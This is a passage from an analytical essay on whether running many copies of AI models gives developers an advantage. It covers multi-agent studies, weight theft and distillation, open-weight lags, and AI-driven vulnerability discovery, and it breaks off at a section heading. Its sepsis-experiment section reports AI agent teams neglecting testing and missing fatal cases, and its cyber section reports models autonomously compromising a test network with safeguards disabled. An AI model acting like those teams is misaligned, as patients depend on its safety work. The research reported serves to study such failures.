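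Repeated answers from a single model can be just as misleading. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, gave GPT-4.1 and Claude models the same 46 science questions. On the questions where both gave the same wrong answer, each model's repeated answers mostly agreed, with average agreement scores of about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. A vote among copies of either model would usually have confirmed the mistake. There were only 12 such questions, too few to show that the two developers' models share errors more often than chance would predict.

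*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) also measured a limit on what better selection among models can achieve. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with open-ended answers, all 17 models failed on the same 5.2% of problems, so no way of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. On GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, at least one of 52 models answered each of the 130 questions correctly. But GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice, so even if all 52 models guessed, at least one would nearly always be right. The MATH-500 result is therefore the better guide to work that requires producing an answer rather than picking one from a list.

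### Joint projects and Amdahl's law

In a joint project, some steps have to wait for others. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that such steps limit what a computer gains from more processors, and the same arithmetic applies to workers. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, and n copies divide the rest evenly, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

| Copies | 1% sequential | 5% sequential | 20% sequential |
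|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 20 | 5 |

If a project would take one copy 100 days and 5% of the work must be done in sequence, a hundred copies would finish it in just under 6 days and a thousand in 5.1 days. The extra 900 copies would save about 20 hours, while making the original hundred twice as fast would save three days.

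In Dean's forecast, running 1,000 fast instances instead of 440,000 slow ones on the same chips produces far fewer tokens in total. But on a project where 5% of the work is sequential, the fast instances would finish about 29 times as fast, because each one gets through the sequential steps 30 times as fast. A better model that needs fewer steps would have a similar advantage. So even if copying is free, an owner whose copies work on a joint project still has to trade quality against quantity.

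Amdahl's law leaves out the effort of coordination, which makes its estimates of speedup optimistic. Ten workers form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a thousand form 499,500. Sequential work also includes waiting for a laboratory result, which is one way that scarce inputs from outside the team can limit what the team achieves.

### When researchers duplicate each other's work

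Research has another source of diminishing returns, because two people may discover the same thing. Charles Jones, whose review of Romer's work supplied the example of the second computer factory, allows for this in his own model of economic growth:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, φ describes how much old ideas help or hinder the search for new ones, and δ is a constant. The duplication parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 there is no duplication, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas they produce. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers produces only 41% more ideas.

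The value of λ matters a great deal when AI can increase the number of researchers so quickly. A thousand times as many researchers would have 178 times as many ideas if λ is 0.75, 32 times as many if it is 0.5, and fewer than 6 times as many if it is 0.25. Economists have not settled on a value. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled the published estimates in a meta-analysis because they varied so much that the size of the effect was difficult to assess.

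Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implicitly sets λ to 1. If output instead rises with the power λ of the effective workforce, and training still substitutes for inference at the rate c, it becomes proportional to

(I × T^c)^λ

With c = 1, doubling both training and inference compute multiplies output by 4^λ, which is 4 at λ = 1, 2.8 at λ = 0.75 and 2 at λ = 0.5. Below 0.5, output less than doubles, so returns are no longer increasing. The loss from a lower λ applies to research and similar work, but not to processing insurance claims.

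Estimates from human research may not carry over to AI. A growing profession may have to recruit less able people, but the thousandth copy of a model is as good as the first. A single coordinator can also assign a different question to every instance, which no one can do for all the world's laboratories. On the other hand, a thousand instances with the same prompt are quite likely to try the same obvious idea, whereas human researchers at least have different educations.

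### Dividing one task among several agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the most systematic comparison of single agents and teams. They tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks, including web research, financial analysis, software engineering and planning in a game. Each configuration used models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and one of five structures: a single agent, independent agents whose outputs were combined, agents reporting to a coordinator, agents talking to each other, or a mixture of the last two. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same.

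Teams with a coordinator scored up to 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can examine different parts of a problem separately. Teams whose agents talked to each other scored 9.2% higher than a single agent on web research. In the planning game, where each move depends on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent, partly because a single agent has the whole history of the task, while a team has to compress that history into messages. These figures are relative changes, not percentage points.

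Kim and colleagues calculated that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work before combining it. They also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Better models will pass that level on more tasks, which would make teams less useful for today's work and useful mainly for harder problems.

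These results weaken the argument from copying less than the 70% loss suggests. Because the budget was fixed, a larger team meant fewer tokens for each agent, whereas a company that adds a second agent with its own chips takes nothing from the first. The study shows that dividing a fixed amount of compute among agents can be wasteful, but it didn't test what happens when numbers and compute grow together. Its statistical model also explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

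### Nine agents and a sepsis test

A team can also behave differently from its members. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 consulting and software tasks to single agents and to teams. The teams met business goals better but followed the model's ethical rules less well.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In one experiment, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked from 400 synthetic patient records. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The team was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Of the 100 test patients,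 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. No software could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

Srinivasan and colleagues repeated each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's software did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points with two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from one agent, or from a team on another task, therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team will behave.

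The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to attempt a repair when they did discover it. On average across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but the gap fell to 4 points once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. Another Claude model had labelled the behaviours from the agents' transcripts, so the labels may contain errors. The explanation also worked less well for the news task.

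But experiments with different team structures support the explanation. Having programmers review each other's code did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's code, usually worked better. The most reliable arrangement added a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements. On the sepsis task, it raised the average score by 32 points, to slightly above a single agent's.

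The low scores show that adding copies can change which goal gets priority. Missing more cases also saved money, so the teams weren't necessarily worse programmers. All the models were Anthropic's, and other companies' models might respond differently.

### What copies can share

A defender of the fourth premise could reply that copies ought to cooperate better than people. They start with the same knowledge and vocabulary, so nobody has to train a new colleague. The developer has trained them towards the same goals, and they have no careers to protect. An owner can also give a hundred new instances the full record of what one instance has done, while nobody can copy a human expert's memory this way.

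Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of agents had most of these advantages. Every agent had the same weights, and therefore the same general knowledge, and worked towards the same goal, yet the teams still neglected the patients. But the agents did not share their reasoning or chat histories, so anything one agent discovered reached the others only through messages or files.

Sharing the full record would help with that, but long prompts greatly reduce the number of tokens that a set of chips can produce, and an instance that inherits another instance's record also inherits any mistakes in it. The reply is still partly right, because appointing a safety lead took an instruction to the project manager, and the owner can copy that instruction to every other team for free, whereas a human company that finds a better way to organise has to persuade and retrain its staff.

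### A search by 949 sessions

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a biological search that used many copies of one model. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Anthropic's scientists gave only high-level direction. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists first noticed as an unusual pattern of repeated DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes.

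*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The agents recovered about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and sent 19 reports to human reviewers. The pattern in Anthropic's announcement came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading raw DNA from a virus found repeats beside an unusual enzyme.

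The "about 950 agents" in reports were 949 sessions over 21.5 hours, many of which may not have run at the same time. The sessions used 215.6 million tokens, or roughly 2,800 a second. If the agents had written all of these tokens at 35 a second, about 80 instances running continuously would have been enough. At the human thinking speed of 240,000 tokens a day, the total equals about 900 working days. At 8 million tokens a day, the high estimate for software tasks, it equals only 27.

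This work suited copies because agents could examine most candidates separately, reviewers could reject weak ones, and one interesting find was enough. It is harder to tell how much running so many sessions contributed, because Anthropic did not report a comparable search with a tenth as many.

Biologists also disputed how new the finding was. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that it matched unpublished work his team had been sharing with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that the team had studied the enzymes for four years, and that Mestre worried Anthropic had used the shared work in training. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, that its biology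 team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It acknowledged that other scientists had already identified the enzyme itself. Nobody has published evidence that Claude learned of the pattern from the Copenhagen team.

If both sides are right, a human group and a group of copies did the same work, which is the kind of duplication that λ measures. More agents could not have prevented it, because the literature they searched did not include unpublished work.

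The biologist Lucas Harrington raised a different objection in a post described in *Media Monitor* (2026). He argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic's scientists did not know what the system did and had not yet shown that the enzyme was active. They were doing all the laboratory work themselves.

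## How rivals obtain the same model or its abilities

A rival with the weights of Claude Mythos 5 could have run the same DNA search for the price of 215.6 million tokens. Near-free copying helps anyone who has the weights, so the argument from copying depends on its fifth premise, that the leader can keep rivals from getting the same model. A rival may steal the weights, train on the model's answers or work out the same methods independently. A developer may also give its weights away, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 in July 2026.

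### Stealing the weights

A rival that steals a model's file gains the owner's whole quality lead at once, because the copy works as well as the original. The owner still has the original, so it may not notice the theft. The file is also quick to move. Kimi K3 fills 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which a 10-gigabit network link could carry in about 21 minutes.

A rival that steals a model still needs chips to run it. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would produce 20 times as much after the theft, but still only a fifth of the leader's output.

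Ord adds that stolen weights are worth less when a model takes a lot of computing power to run, since the thief can then run fewer instances. The number of instances the owner can run falls by the same factor, so the ratio between the two doesn't change. Ord's point therefore matters most for thieves with few chips, such as criminal groups, and much less for a government with large data centres.

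The weights also don't reveal the data and procedures that produced them, so a thief can run a stolen model without being able to train its successor. Running the model well also takes engineering. The developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, had to redesign part of its memory management for K3, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), even though Moonshot had described the model's design publicly. Someone who stole a closed model might have to do similar work without such a description, unless they also stole the owner's software.

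### Training on another model's answers

A rival can distill a better model using only its answers, without its weights file. The rival then has its own weights, which it can copy freely.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. According to Anthropic, the companies wanted Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and using software tools. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to them with "high confidence", based largely on data about the requests, but its statement doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't easily check the attribution.

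Those 16 million exchanges are a small amount of text for a large developer. If each answer had 10,000 tokens, a generous guess, the total would be 160 billion tokens. OpenAI's models produced over 100 times as much every day in late 2025. At $50 per million tokens, the price of Claude Fable 5, the answers would cost $8 million.

Besides the answers, a distiller needs a capable model to train and, Anthropic argues, advanced chips to distill at this scale. The distiller's model learns mainly the skills that the questions cover. The distiller also has to wait until the better model is on sale. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, but it still had to train its own model on the answers. A leader could stop customers from distilling its models by selling no access, but it would then lose the income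 that pays for its chips.

The accusations grew after Moonshot launched K3. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 and obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed it. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only in June, so its outputs could probably have affected only the last stages of K3's training, though Moonshot might have used earlier Claude models before that.

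In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations against Chinese companies baseless and pointed to the very short time between the American and Chinese releases. The spokesperson also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but did not name any of those companies.

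Better evidence that distillation matters comes from what happened when it became harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that safeguards against distillation had helped to delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship of the Chinese developer Z.ai. The safeguards could hardly have done so unless Z.ai had been relying on other models' answers. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many weights as the delayed model. Z.ai claims that a new design lets the smaller model match models about three or four times its size. If both accounts are right, the safeguards slowed Z.ai but did not stop it.

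### Working out the same methods

A rival can also reach the leader's level through its own research. This takes longer than theft and requires a full training run, but the rival ends up with staff who know how to train the next model.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks K3 is largely a case of this. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he attributes the model to good work on known ingredients such as data, algorithms and training environments. Some of these came from other companies' published research. K3 has many specialised parts, only a few of which process each token, and it uses an Nvidia method that makes this design cheaper to run. Moonshot added its own designs, and says K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computing power as Kimi K2 did, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*.

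Lambert's explanation and the distillation charge could both be true. Moonshot could have trained a strong model by its own methods and then improved it with Claude's answers. No public evidence shows how much each contributed.

### Kimi K3 and other people's chips

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 through its own app and cloud service. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token, about three times as many as Kimi K2.6. Moonshot described K3 as competitive with Fable 5 (Gordon 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*), but acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Morningstar, *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*). Only those two models scored higher than K3 on the index published by Artificial Analysis, a testing company.

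Three days later, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers. It said that demand had come close to the capacity of its GPUs (AI chips) within 48 hours. Existing subscribers kept their access, but many users found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

On 27 July, Moonshot published K3's weights, as it had promised at the launch. A few days earlier, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, had told Krywko (2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*) that opening the weights would let K3 run on computing capacity that other companies had already paid for.

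Several companies offered K3 the same day. Moonshot had given Baseten the weights early so that Baseten could prepare. Fireworks AI ran the model in American data centres, and Microsoft's cloud customers could soon use it there through Microsoft's platform, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). CoreWeave let customers load the weights onto its racks of Nvidia GB300 chips.

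None of them could run it on a small machine. The table below shows how many chips one running copy needs. The first three rows are the smallest sets that vLLM lists. The fourth comes from NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* and may not be the minimum.

| Chip | Chips for one running copy of K3 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 8 |
| AMD MI355X | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 or GB200 | 16 |
| Nvidia H200 (an older type) | 32 |

Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more chips. An analyst quoted by Morningstar said that running it well takes racks costing $4 million to $6 million each. Renting is a cheaper way to start. An Nvidia B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, according to an index in The Business Times, so eight cost about $1,400 a day.

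The most informative account is *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans, a small host that had no deal with Moonshot and no advance notice. Umans says it had K3 running before the end of 27 July and on general sale by 1 August. Packard took 13 months to go from agreeing to build the Merlin to starting production, but it had to build factories, whereas Umans could use chips and free software that already existed.

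Eight B200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes of memory, slightly too little to hold the model's weights. Umans's first setup used 16 B200s and could safely handle two AI agents at once, but it stopped making progress with four. Dividing the model differently across the same chips made room for about 150 long sessions. For its commercial service, Umans chose 16 B300s, which reached 1,163 tokens a second with 64 simultaneous users in a test with 8,000-token prompts.

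At that rate, the chips would generate about 100 million tokens a day. That is the output of 116 workers at Davidson's 10 tokens a second, or about 13 workers each producing 8 million tokens a day, the high estimate for software tasks. Anyone could download K3, but running a million workers on this setup would take 140,000 to 1.3 million B300 chips.

Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Willison found seven hosts on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, and most charged the same. At those prices, the 16 chips could earn up to about $4,000 a day if they were always busy. Renting them at the November rate would cost $2,800 a day, so a host would have to keep them about 70% busy to cover the rent. This estimate leaves out discounts for text the model has already read, and rents may have been different in August. The free file saved these companies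 the cost of training, but the cost of running the model still made up a large part of the price.

Moonshot kept some control through K3's licence. A company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue, counting its affiliates, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. According to Umans, official partners share revenue with the developer. Moonshot can therefore still legally stop some companies from using K3 commercially, which may be one reason the hosts didn't undercut it.

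Customers paid much less for Kimi K3 than for the leading closed model. Fortune (2026) gives prices of $15 for K3 and $50 for Fable 5, and reports that the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi its "lower-level" coding work. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* reports that K3 solved 92.7% of 480 software tasks, compared with 94.8% for Claude Opus 5, at about half the cost per task. Fireworks sells access to K3, so it had an interest in that result.

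Moonshot had trained K3, one of the best models in the world, but did not have enough chips to serve its own customers, while companies that had trained nothing comparable could run more copies. Releasing K3's weights allowed more copies to run, but on other companies' chips. Some of those companies were in the United States, whose export controls had made chips scarce for Moonshot.

### How long a lead lasts

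*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind.

Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can complete in half of their attempts, and puts the lag at about 4.4 months. At that lag, the best closed model can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open model can, so if the closed model can manage 12 hours of work, the open one can manage about seven hours.

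The lag is longer in some fields. In cybersecurity, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, had measured a lag of four to seven months with slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so these numbers don't show that the gap has started to grow again. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

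The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those whose questions are private. Developers can train a model towards a public test, deliberately or by accident, and some critics said this had happened with K3. The three-month estimate is probably too short for work that doesn't resemble a well-known benchmark.

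These are also gaps between released models, so a developer's real lead is longer if it uses a better model internally before selling it. But its lead over another company with a closed model may be only a few weeks.

### What three months are worth

One reading of these figures is that a leader can't expect its advantage to last, because within a year anyone will be able to download a model that can do whatever the best one does now. The opposite reading is that a lead of a few months is enough if the leader has many more chips.

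Suppose a leader can run a million instances and a rival can run 100,000, and the rival gets an equally good model three months later. By then the leader's instances have done three million months of work. The rival needs 30 months to do as much, and the leader keeps working in the meantime. If the rival had enough chips to run a million instances too, it would need only three months.

The 30-month figure applies if research output grows in proportion to the number of copies. For research with a duplication parameter λ of 0.5, ten times as many instances make discoveries only about 3.2 times as fast, so the rival needs nine and a half months instead of 30. If the useful work is limited, 100,000 instances may be enough to do all of it. Once the leader publishes a discovery or sells a product based on it, the rival may also be able to copy the discovery without repeating the search.

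So a short lead is most useful when the leader can finish something before the rival starts and the rival can't copy the result. For example, the leader can use instances of its current model to help with research for the next one, then keep the new weights secret. A lead is least useful to a developer with few chips, such as Moonshot. Even if K3 had been the best model in the world, Moonshot could not have done much with it in three months of exclusive use.

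On balance, the evidence suggests that chips matter more than secrecy over any period longer than about half a year. The fifth premise holds for a few months at a time, after which a rival can have a model of similar quality but still needs its own hardware to run many copies. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences meant to restrict Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The rule could limit the quality of their models as well as the number of copies they run. According to people who spoke to The Business Times, Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing power could stretch the time between its major models from six months to a year or more.

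## Finding and fixing software flaws with many copies

A lead of six or seven months in cybersecurity gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers can download a model that finds the same flaws. Whether defenders can use that time is a good test of the argument from copying, because few kinds of work suit copies better than finding software flaws. The work is digital, instances can search different programs without waiting for each other, and a computer can often confirm that a crash or break-in happened. This case also tests the sixth premise, that the rest of the economy can use what the copies produce.

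### Twelve runs out of twelve

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

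The institute has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls. It has been through a security design review and contains no planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the range in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

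The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run cost about $50 in computing and took 5 hours 18 minutes, during which a real company's security staff might have noticed an intruder. But Sol presumably had the same advantages and still failed, so they don't explain the difference between the models.

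Extra runs of Sol had achieved nothing, and a model that never succeeds can't meet the value-to-cost condition, however little each run costs. But the test is too small to prove that Sol could never get into the network. If Sol had 12 runs like the others, a model with a 5% chance of success per run would still have a 54% chance of failing every time. With 100 independent runs, the same model would almost certainly succeed at least once. The result for GPT-6.2 Astra is firmer, because 12 successes in 12 runs imply a success rate above 78%, with 95% confidence. Each further run on a network like this one is cheap and will probably work. Trying a hundred such networks would cost about $17,000.

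Another evaluator found a more gradual improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on a set of challenges involving real software and hardware rose as follows:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On the first three levels, somebody with enough chips could probably have matched some of Astra's successes by running Sol more often. On the elite challenges, neither model succeeded at all. (Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what a model finds difficult.)

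Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The safeguards would apply to customers using the public versions of the two models. But if open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, anyone could download a model this capable in the first half of 2027, and its developer could not control how people use it.

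### A hundred thousand recorded flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and CVE is the public catalogue of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 new entries in 2026 up to 9 November. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, from the French technology site Clubic, reports that the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. The two counts probably follow different rules, since the year's average of about 300 new entries a day is too low to explain the difference.

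Models had become much better at this work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from finding under 20% of vulnerabilities on CyberGym, an academic test, in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026. VulnCheck, a vulnerability-data company, attributes most of the surge to AI. Epoch AI looked only at flaws reported by 21 well-known organisations, to avoid low-quality submissions. It thinks easier discovery is almost certainly part of the cause, but possibly not all of it.

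Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and Clubic reports that this share has stayed roughly level. If the total has doubled while the share held steady, attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws as before, or some 1,400 so far in 2026. They have exploited 2 of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic, compared with about 6 at the usual rate. The numbers are small, but a low share is what one would hope for when defenders learn of a flaw first.

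### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and software projects access to Mythos models so that they can search for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. Anyone may read and reuse the code of such software, and the people who look after it, called maintainers, are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the results, which stood as follows on 2 November:

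| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models proposed a flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The steps are not a strict sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went directly to maintainers without the outside review.

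VulnCheck counted far fewer fixes from the same records. It found 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The higher count, 629, includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while the 217 covers only entries with the status "fixed" (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Maintainers had therefore fixed between 4% and 12% of the findings reported to them.

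VulnCheck also compared the ledger with its state on 8 September. In eight weeks, Anthropic had added 11,813 candidates, and the number marked as fixed had risen by 15.

Patches take time and many of the reports were new, but that explains only part of the backlog. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 over those eight weeks, and Anthropic's policy was to give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. But even if all 629 fixes were for entries listed by September, about three-quarters of those older entries would still have no fix.

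### Which steps copies can do

After a model reports a possible flaw, someone has to check whether it is real, discard duplicates, and judge how serious it is. Then someone has to write a fix, test and approve it, release it, and install it on the affected computers. Copies of the model can help with most of these steps, but they help much less with some than with others.

On 8 October, Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. About 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws had been reviewed. By 2 November, there were about 9,000 more candidates, but only a few hundred more had been reviewed.

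About 28,000 candidates had by then received neither an outside review nor a direct report. If each took two hours to check, which is a guess, checking them all would take 57,000 hours, or a year's work for about 30 people. Anthropic could easily afford to hire that many, but it would probably have more trouble getting the judgement of the few people who know a particular program well.

There is also a backlog after review. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws remain unreported because of limited capacity.

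Copies cause some of this work themselves. The ledger lists 1,654 duplicates, more than a fifth of its entries. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so these are mostly cases of Claude finding one flaw twice. Jones's λ measures this kind of duplication. It should be among the easier problems to solve, since a model can compare a new finding with a list of old ones. VulnCheck instead treats the duplicates as a sign that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, which doesn't fit Anthropic's definition.

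Judging how serious a flaw is can be harder. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A computer can confirm that a program crashes, but whether the crash is a security problem depends on how people use the program and what its maintainers have promised.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that curl published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were awaiting assessment. By contrast, outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But the firms count a bug as real even if its maintainers would never fix it, and curl is only one project. Security researchers have also studied curl for years, so it probably has fewer serious flaws left and produces more false alarms.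 Still, Stenberg may spend an hour or more on a false alarm that took Anthropic very little computing to produce. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

Copies are more useful for writing the fix. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) promises maintainers a patch or a temporary remedy with each report where possible. For now, people still approve the fixes. Under a scanning scheme that The Next Web (2026) described in August, a person has to review every patch before anyone applies it. This review is important because a hasty fix can break other software that relies on the program.

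Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so that they have time to design patches, according to an article on longform.social. In response, Anthropic agrees on a pace with a project before sending a large batch, and it has put $35 million of credits into a fund for patching open-source software and automating that work. Its *OSS Scanner* also offers unreviewed reports straight from its models to projects that can already keep up with the human-verified ones. Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis, objects that the scanner moves the checking onto the people Glasswing had promised to help. The scheme is voluntary, which answers part of his objection, but someone still has to read the extra reports.

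From January 2027, Anthropic will also normally give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix others, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. Anthropic argues that the old deadline was based on the assumption that a flaw would stay private for months, but now, when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. If so, waiting longer leaves users exposed to attackers who find the flaw independently. But if maintainers cannot work faster, the shorter deadline will make more flaws public before there is a fix.

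An attacker needs far fewer of these steps. A successful break-in shows that the flaw is real, and nobody has to approve it. When searching costs little money for both sides, the attacker can use the results immediately, while the defender has to wait for the remaining steps.

### Where repair keeps up

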